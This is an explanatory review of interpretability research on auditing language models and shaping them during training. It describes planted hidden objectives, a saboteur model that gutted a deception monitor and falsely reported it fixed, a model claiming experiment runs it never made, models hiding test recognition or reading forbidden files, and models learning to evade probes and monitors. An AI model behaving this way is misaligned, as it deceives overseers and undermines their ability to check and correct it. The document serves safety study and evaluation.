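Amodei's position has also changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he reported that Anthropic had begun to use mechanistic interpretability to audit new models before release. By September he was also arguing for slower development, and said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) describes an essay from the same month in which Amodei supported placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and conceded that, in Anthropic's own safety reports, "we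 are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team has shifted its focus from fully understanding how networks work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be getting less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nanda had listed reading this reasoning among the most promising behavioural methods. If this method stops working, the case for internal evidence becomes stronger even if probes don't improve.

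Anthropic has also developed a tool that puts activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

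## What auditing experiments have found

Researchers use auditing games to measure how often auditing methods succeed. One group trains a model to have a particular objective or habit. A second group, which does not know what the first group planted, investigates the model and reports its findings. The first group knows the right answer, so it can grade the report. Repeating the game with different tools shows which ones help.

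Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. As in biology, it is uncertain how far the results carry over.

### A model that played to its graders

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's answers to imitate human judges. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as giving any recipe a higher score if it included chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing all 52 and had it practise exploiting 47. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. When asked, it did not disclose this objective.

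Four teams investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and to its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the model's odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams correctly identified the reward models' mistakes as the cause and listed all 52. The fourth team, the only one with no access to the training data, failed.

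The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the mistakes. They could then get the full list of mistakes by reading those documents or asking the model about the subject. The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", checked which sparse autoencoder features activated, and found one that responded most strongly to the documents about reward models.

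Anthropic then found the documents just as easily without using the model, by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. This worked because the sentence and the documents were both about misbehaving AI. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that a model's secrets can be read from its activations.

Sparse autoencoders did better on a harder search, in which the auditor knows only that the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for that recipe brings up other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is better evidence than a search result because it connects the documents to the behaviour, although the researchers already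 knew what they were looking for.

The game is therefore stronger evidence for giving auditors the training data than for giving them interpretability tools. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that in a real case there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer after the first time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead and tested it on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

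Four models learned each behaviour, two from documents that described it and two from example conversations that demonstrated it. In each pair, it was harder to get one model to confess than the other.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, about 11,600 in total.

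| What the agent had in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
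| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. The helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. None of the three best tools uses the model's internals.

The five tools that do use internals were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and the activation oracle. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations into the words they most strongly predict. The activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations.

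These tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and confessed more easily, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations and confessed more easily. With models that confessed less easily, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. The hardest models had learned from conversations and rarely confessed. On these, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

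Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. On one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found it in 15 with each of two tools that used a helper model. No internal tool helped the agent find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Making the model write the user's messages revealed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another. The "users" the model wrote kept claiming to work for Anthropic, so the agent checked how the model treated people from different companies.

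Black-box tools may have done better partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. With a helper, text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. A model asked to continue raw text may well reproduce something like those documents, but a behaviour that arose by accident might not come from such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

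AuditBench also measures only part of what a regulator needs to know. It gives no false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it was looking for one. Allowing ten guesses is generous too, since an auditor who gave a regulator ten different accusations, one of them true, would have a weak case for blocking a product.

### Why informative tools did not help the agent

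Before the main experiment, the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the models by checking whether the tools' outputs contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on these checks but did not help the agent succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

Agents often did not use a tool, or used it badly. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, they never called it. When they could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model fixed much of this by trying many prompts automatically.

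Tools could also distract the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They more often found a model's habit of deferring to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often found an excessive concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60).

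The last reason is that the agent sometimes failed to turn a good clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for that kind of cheating. The agent also misinterpreted behavioural evidence. Summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

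Better agents will probably reduce the first two problems. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The third problem may last longer, because an auditor has to pick the right idea from a huge number of possibilities, and a list of active features rules out only some of them. For now, a tool's accuracy in isolation is a poor predictor of how useful it will be in an audit.

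### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

An auditor can also reach the right conclusion but support it with worthless evidence. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Each report had to identify the issues in the passage and cite evidence for them. Some reports drew on notes about the text, such as selected quotations, and others on internal evidence, such as sparse autoencoder features recorded when a second model processed the passage. In a control condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and the model writing the report was not told.

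Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. In the control condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. These reports were mostly right about the passage but cited internal evidence that had nothing to do with it. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

Reports with the right internal evidence cited 10.1 items on average and those with the wrong internal evidence cited 9.7, so counting citations would not have revealed the problem. Compared with notes on the text alone, genuine internal evidence left correctness almost unchanged (4.60 against 4.68) but lowered the score for tying claims to the passage from 4.52 to 3.25. Reviewers found reports based on both notes and internal evidence slightly more useful than reports based on notes alone (4.92 against 4.68). But the combined package contained about seven times as many items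 as the notes, so Yoo does not claim that the internal evidence caused the improvement.

The auditing model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have noticed the mismatch. The auditor could also miss the mismatch and still answer correctly, because it could work out the answer from the passage. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no such passage, so the same carelessness could produce a wrong conclusion. Anyone who commissions an audit based on internal evidence could use Yoo's control by including some evidence from a different model and seeing whether the auditor objects.

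### Catching saboteurs from their behaviour

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether behavioural evidence would let Anthropic's usual pre-release audit catch a model that was sabotaging the company's own work. They prepared three saboteur and two benign versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mostly when the work concerned Anthropic. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It emptied the lists of patterns the monitor used to detect deception, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

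An automated agent tested the models in about 700 scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits and is an author of the study, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but its overall summaries of the other two omitted it, and those two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. An average can hide rare sabotage. If 20 transcripts out of 2,000 scored 9 for misbehaviour and the rest scored 2, the average would be 2.07, close to the 2.00 of a model that never does anything terrible. Bowman found the sabotage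 by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

The saboteurs were harder to catch because the benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells. If the comparison model had been the production version of Sonnet 4.5, the agent would have caught every saboteur without help. In a real audit, though, nobody can be sure the comparison model is that well behaved.

The test was also easy in other ways. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to be hard to detect, and they expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. The experiment also left out models that recognise an audit and behave well until it is over, which are the main reason to want internal evidence. Unlike AuditBench, it included innocent models, but only two, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

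### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

In most of these games, researchers planted the behaviour through brief extra training on a narrow subject. Such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which may make its traces easier to find. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt.

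Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They looked for odd responses to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". The model got the function's range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the familiar names had been causing the error.

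The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to substantially change the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder (which puts activations into words). None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The result was the same when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

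The tools usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated a cause and its effect in only 0.6% of cases. In the randomNum example, the cause appeared openly in the prompt with everything else, so an auditor had no out-of-place concept to notice.

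Karvonen and colleagues also question whether these descriptions suggest ideas that people would otherwise miss. They looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour.

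These results do not rule out a role for the tools. The predictors could only read activations, whereas the best internal evidence in the omelette example came from switching features on and off. Anyone with access to the model could also have answered the questions by editing the prompt, so the experiment is only a stand-in for cases where no such check exists. A hidden objective acquired by accident might be more like a planted one than like the randomNum mistake, because it too would come from training and not from the prompt. Nobody has yet tested the tools on a confirmed example of such an accidental objective.

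How researchers build a model organism also affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined two sets of models that others had released and found that the training had damaged many of them. Some models in one set had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. When asked to explain a decision, one answered only yes or no, because its training had consisted of one-word answers. If an auditor learns nothing from such a model, this damage may be the reason. In the other set, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models).

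Wang and colleagues built and audited 163 medical models, each with one of three biases, which were a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or to give Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor found the racial bias easiest to detect and the age bias hardest. All the internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias. Questioning worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

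Damage to a model's abilities was not always associated with behaviours being harder to find, so researchers cannot simply correct for it. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage caused the differences. They are still a good reason not to assume that a success rate measured on one set of model organisms would hold for a commercial model.

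### Internal evidence in real pre-release assessments

Developers have begun to use evidence from inside their models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals.

The researchers compared the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. On prompts that tempted the model to misbehave, some of the sparse autoencoder features that had strengthened most were about fake, fictional or machine-generated content. The finished model also said more often that it was being tested. These findings led the researchers to run the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they suppressed the model's representation of being tested.

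The resulting rate of misaligned actions was 8 or 9%, the highest for any direction tested, and most directions gave 5% or less. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced no misaligned actions, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the model. Suppression raised the rate from zero to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Without suppression, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time in the first set of scenarios and more than 40% of the time in the research-sabotage scenarios.

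Anthropic concluded that part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over its predecessors came from recognising tests, and that the rest was real. The UK's AI Security Institute helped with this interpretation by finding that the model was not much better than earlier ones at identifying tests when asked to. Anthropic therefore thought that the ability had existed for some time and that training had made it more prominent. This qualifies Google DeepMind's later description of the model as having become much better at recognising tests.

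Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 after the audit and still judged it very likely to be one of the most trustworthy models yet. But the company relied less on its own behavioural scores, which it now knew were somewhat too favourable, and called for more realistic tests. It also recommended making audits of models' internals a standard part of pre-release testing.

A year later, Anthropic had automated much of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an investigator based on Claude that read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder. The investigator looked for places where the model's activations did not match what the model had written, and people then reviewed the patterns it found.

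In one case, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, repeatedly encouraging the user to see friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but descriptions of the model's activations included "reward-model scoring example". In another case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs". It had not run anything, and its activations at that point were described as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

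An auditor could catch the second lie without internal evidence, since the model could not run code in that session. The activations add a reason to think the model was not just confused, which matters for deciding how to fix the problem. The first case is harder to check because a model that was not being graded should also behave well. The description may be right, but the transcript cannot confirm it.

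Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these patterns, which resembled those in earlier models. However, the investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early version of the model. This approach is sensible for learning more about known problems but poor for detecting a misaligned model that behaves perfectly in every test, which was the original reason for examining models' internals.

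In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because Claude models' misbehaviour during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how far the model could speed up AI research, and another outside partner saw it exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic analysed the model's internals itself.

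## Using interpretability to shape a model during training

An auditor examines a finished model, when a fault may be expensive to fix. Developers can act earlier by making training favour models that work in the way they want. The usual method is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. The penalty, or regulariser, measures something else the developer wants to avoid, such as reliance on postcodes, and λ sets how much weight the penalty gets.

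This can work because very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Suppose a lender's training could produce a model that relies on postcodes, with a task loss of 0.30 and a penalty of 0.5, or one that ignores them, with a task loss of 0.33 and no penalty. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.35 and 0.33, so training favours the model that ignores postcodes. If λ is 0.05, the first total falls to 0.325, so training favours the model that relies on them. The lender's choice of λ determines how much accuracy it is willing to give up.

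### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised networks for being sensitive to inputs that they should ignore. Their training minimises

task loss + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( *A*ₙⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to answer *k* for training example *n*. Someone who knows the subject sets *A*ₙⱼ to 1 if input *j* should not matter for that example, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would change if that input changed slightly, so the middle term grows when the network is sensitive to something irrelevant. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large parameters θ.

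Ross and colleagues tested the effect of marking parts of an image as irrelevant during training, using pictures of handwritten digits. An ordinary network read 96% of new digits correctly. The researchers then put a small grey square in a random corner of every picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the square matched the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. A network trained on these pictures scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, because it had learned to rely on the squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level of the ordinary network.

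The penalty did not reduce accuracy in this test because the shortcut had stopped working. If the squares had still indicated the digits, the network that relied on them would probably have scored higher. λ₁ is also hard to choose for this reason, since developers normally choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-back data, which usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the task loss are about the same size. If λ₁ is much higher, the network does no better than guessing.

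Somebody also has to know which inputs are irrelevant and mark them. An experiment with tiny coloured images required about 1,000 marked images, or 50 if every training batch included some of them. When nobody knows what to mark, Ross and colleagues suggest training one network, then training another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first relied on most. An expert can then choose among the networks. In the digit experiment, the second network already ignored the squares.

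Training a model to ignore an input is not always enough. Ross and colleagues cite the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. A penalty on the asthma input would have stopped the model from treating asthma as a good sign, but also from learning that it is dangerous.

### Penalising complexity

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, wanted networks that a person could follow step by step. Their method fits a decision tree that reproduces the network's yes-or-no predictions, then counts how many questions the tree asks before it reaches an answer. The penalty is the average over *N* examples:

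Ω(*W*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ PathLength(tree, *x*ₙ)

where *W* stands for the network's parameters. Training needs a penalty that changes smoothly as the parameters change, but a tree can suddenly gain or lose a branch. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to estimate Ω from *W* and used its estimate as the penalty.

One experiment used hourly measurements from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis to predict five outcomes, including whether a patient would need mechanical ventilation. The table gives each model's AUC for ventilation, which is the chance that the model ranks a patient who needed ventilation above one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The path lengths are totals for all five outcomes.

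| Model | AUC for ventilation | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 100 units, no tree penalty | 0.878 | 94 |
| The same, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 61 |
| The same, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48 |
| The same, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26 |
| Network with 5 units, no tree penalty | 0.880 | 45 |
| Decision tree trained directly | 0.851 | 76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 32 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by a third without reducing accuracy, but stronger penalties made predictions much less accurate. Wu and colleagues conclude that their penalty gives better predictions at short path lengths than ordinary penalties on parameter size. But a smaller network may be worth trying first, because the one with only five units had shorter paths and predicted ventilation better than the large network at λ = 2,000.

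The trees were useful to a specialist in sepsis. The ventilation tree relied on measures of breathing, which made sense. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one, so the team suspected that the data left out something important. But the trees only approximated the network, agreeing with it on 90% of test cases for ventilation and 81% for deaths in hospital. A doctor who read the second tree would therefore misjudge the network's prediction about one time in five.

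### Concept bottlenecks

Developers can also build a readable step into the model. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 and tried them on knee X-rays. The first part of such a model looks at the X-ray and scores concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. The second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. Training can minimise

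error in severity + λ × error in the concepts

A doctor who disagrees with the bone spur score can correct it and see how the prediction changes. Orgad and colleagues have this sort of control in mind when they list concept bottlenecks among the practical uses of interpretability.

The design has drawbacks. People must label the concepts in the training data, and the model loses any useful information that the concepts do not cover. The scores can also carry information that their names do not suggest. If the model gives bone spurs a score of 0.73 in one patient and 0.71 in another, the difference may encode something else about the X-rays that helps to predict severity, in which case the label the doctor reads only partly describes the score.

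In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that one readable step is not enough for a language model, because it shows only one point in a computation with many steps. Yang would include several, but acknowledges that nobody has built a set of symbols that covers as many subjects as a language model does.

### Monotonic constraints in credit scoring

In credit scoring, the duty to give reasons has influenced the choice of model. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%, and a flexible model gives an applicant a risk of 9% with one late payment, 14% with two and 12% with three. The dip at three might come from a handful of unusual borrowers in the data. The lender refuses an applicant with two late payments and gives late payments as the reason. This is accurate, but a third late payment would have lowered the applicant's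 estimated risk.

A monotonic constraint ensures that if two applicants differ only in their number of late payments, the one with more can never be rated the lower risk. Software that builds decision trees can enforce this by rejecting any branch that would break the rule. In a neural network, one way is to forbid negative weights along the paths from that input to the output. The American credit agency Equifax developed a constrained neural network called NeuroDecision so that it could use a network for credit scores and still produce the reasons that lenders have to give.

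The constraint also makes a counterfactual explanation more informative about other cases. If risk can never rise with income, an applicant who learns that £30,000 would have been enough also knows that £35,000 would have been, as long as nothing else changed.

A monotonic model can still use an unlawful input or be far too complicated to read. It also loses accuracy where the true relationship changes direction. For example, someone with no credit cards has no record of repaying, someone with three may be a safe borrower, and someone with fifteen may be in trouble. The lender would have to leave that input unconstrained and accept that the reasons it gives about credit cards may sometimes be odd.

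### Steering a language model while it learns

A language model has no input labelled "flattery" that a developer could penalise. Methods for language models therefore use directions in the activations, like the one Anthropic's researchers subtracted to suppress Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

Developers often want such methods for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning can have surprising side effects. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes earlier work in which models that learned to write insecure code also became more likely to express anti-human views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

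In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. A language model writes two sets of instructions based on a description of the trait, one encouraging it and one discouraging it. The researchers then run the model they are studying with each set, average its activations for each, and subtract one average from the other to get the persona vector.

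To prevent a trait, developers add its vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model then does not have to shift in that direction to fit the data. If the training examples are full of flattery, the vector already supplies it, so the parameters do not have to change much. When the developers stop adding the vector after training, most of the flattery disappears. In tests on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this method limited the growth of malice, sycophancy and false claims. It also harmed the models' general knowledge less than subtracting the vector from a model that had already acquired the trait.

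Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed unwanted concepts during fine-tuning instead. From the directions that were active on the training data, including sparse autoencoder features, they picked out those that seemed unrelated to the intended task. During fine-tuning, they replaced every activation *z* with

*z* − (*z* · *v*) *v*

where *v* is an unwanted direction of length 1. This sets the activation along *v* to zero, so the model has to fit the examples without that concept. When they trained models on insecure code in this way, misaligned answers to other questions fell about tenfold, and the models learned the coding task as well as before.

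Adding a direction and removing one affect learning similarly, because either way the model gains little by strengthening its own use of the concept. Both methods work only if someone has found the right direction. Developers should compare them with simpler options, because Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and ordinary fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

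### Rewards from internal features

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. It works well in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer cheaply. Checking a long factual answer is expensive, because someone has to look up every claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to do the scoring instead. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, and trained Google's Gemma 3 12B in four steps:

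1. Gemma answered questions that called for long factual answers. A larger model with web search then labelled each claim as supported or false.
2. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to locate claims and predict which were false.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate conversation.
4. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trained Gemma on these scores. The reward also depended on whether a language model judged the response to be readable and on topic.

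The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from Gemma itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. So most of the benefit requires the probes to keep running after training. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims, so training and the choice among attempts account for a little under half of the total reduction.

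Scoring outputs with the probes was about 90 times cheaper than scoring them with the larger model and web search. This is a strong practical argument for internal rewards, since a developer could score far more outputs for the same money.

### Removing the sign and leaving the fault

The main objection to using interpretability in training is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. A probe measures a sign of dishonesty. If developers train a model to lower the probe's score, the model may become more honest, or it may stay dishonest in a way that the probe can't detect, leaving developers without a reliable way to check. For this reason, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should never train on interpretability signals.

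Evidence for the objection comes from work on written reasoning. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) notes that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning have learned to evade the monitor.

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, found the same problem with probes. They took two models that readily complied with harmful requests and trained them with a penalty based on a probe for harmful content. When they kept the probe fixed, training moved the models' activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary and the penalty fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

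They then updated the probe after every training step to keep up with the model's changing activations, and this time harmfulness fell substantially. They also trained another model, Qwen3-14B, against probes for dishonesty. Its score on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind and number of probes, and its general abilities did not suffer. New probes could still detect both properties after training, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training) and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness (0.88 and 0.89 before).

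This is good evidence against a complete ban, but the penalty had side effects. It discouraged harmful answers without specifying what a good answer would be. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The models refused outright in at most 1% of cases, and many of their other responses were garbled. The honesty training did not have this problem.

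### How a concept escapes a probe

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, examines why a probe stops working. The team trained an image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures that showed every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. The labels therefore didn't show whether the model should look at the bird or the background. On its worst combination of bird and background, the ordinary model was right only 51.6% of the time.

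To find the direction for "water background", they pasted 64 birds onto both kinds of background and averaged the difference in activations. One of their penalties was the average of

( ∇*s*(*z*) · *v* )²

where *s* is the model's score for a class, *z* is the activation and *v* is the background direction. This is much the same as the penalty that Ross and colleagues used, but applied to a concept inside the model and not to an input. Across the penalties they tried, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%.

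When they kept *v* fixed, the model began to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not cover. Recalculating *v* every 100 training steps largely solved this. Altogether they found three ways for a concept to escape the original probe, which an auditor can tell apart by training new ones on the same layer:

| What happened to the concept | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
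|---|---|---|---|
| It moved to another direction | Fails | Works | Works |
| It changed to a nonlinear form | Fails | Fails | Works |
| It disappeared from the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Methods that remove a concept from activations can leave it encoded in a nonlinear form. Fel and colleagues used a standard method, LEACE, to remove the background in the middle of the network. A new linear probe then had an AUC of 0.59 for the background, close to chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. A developer who had tested only linear probes at the earlier layer would have wrongly concluded that the background was gone. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this mistake by judging their method on the models' answers.

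Fel and colleagues also trained language models to be less sycophantic and to stop cheating on tasks for reward, and new linear probes could still detect the concepts afterwards. In the cheating experiment, the original probe deteriorated badly when training could adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score. It deteriorated much less when the score served only as a reward for the finished text.

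This helps to explain why Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy reads the new model's text, and training cannot change the copy's activations, so the new model can improve its score only by writing something different. Fel and colleagues later found that, for harmful requests, a fixed direction in a frozen copy produced less harmful models than Libon and colleagues' updated probes did at the same level of general ability. A fixed probe may therefore work if the model it reads is also fixed. But the new model could still learn to write text that misleads the copy.

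*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* cites work by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave in which training with lie detectors taught models either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the set-up. It also cites Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner, who found that models learned to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning but not some more complex ones.

### Keeping some measures for the audit

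One reply to the objection is to train against some measures and reserve others for audits. New probes can partly serve as the reserved measures, since they often work when the original probes do not. But training a new probe takes examples of the fault, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective has none. The reserved measures should therefore include different kinds of evidence, such as behaviour in realistic tasks.

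Developers can also make a reserved measure unreliable without training on it, by retesting until a model passes. Suppose an audit misses a certain fault 10% of the time, and the developer retrains the model after each failure and tries again. If every version has the fault and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of seven versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. To prevent this, an auditor could limit attempts or require the developer to find the cause of a failure before trying again.

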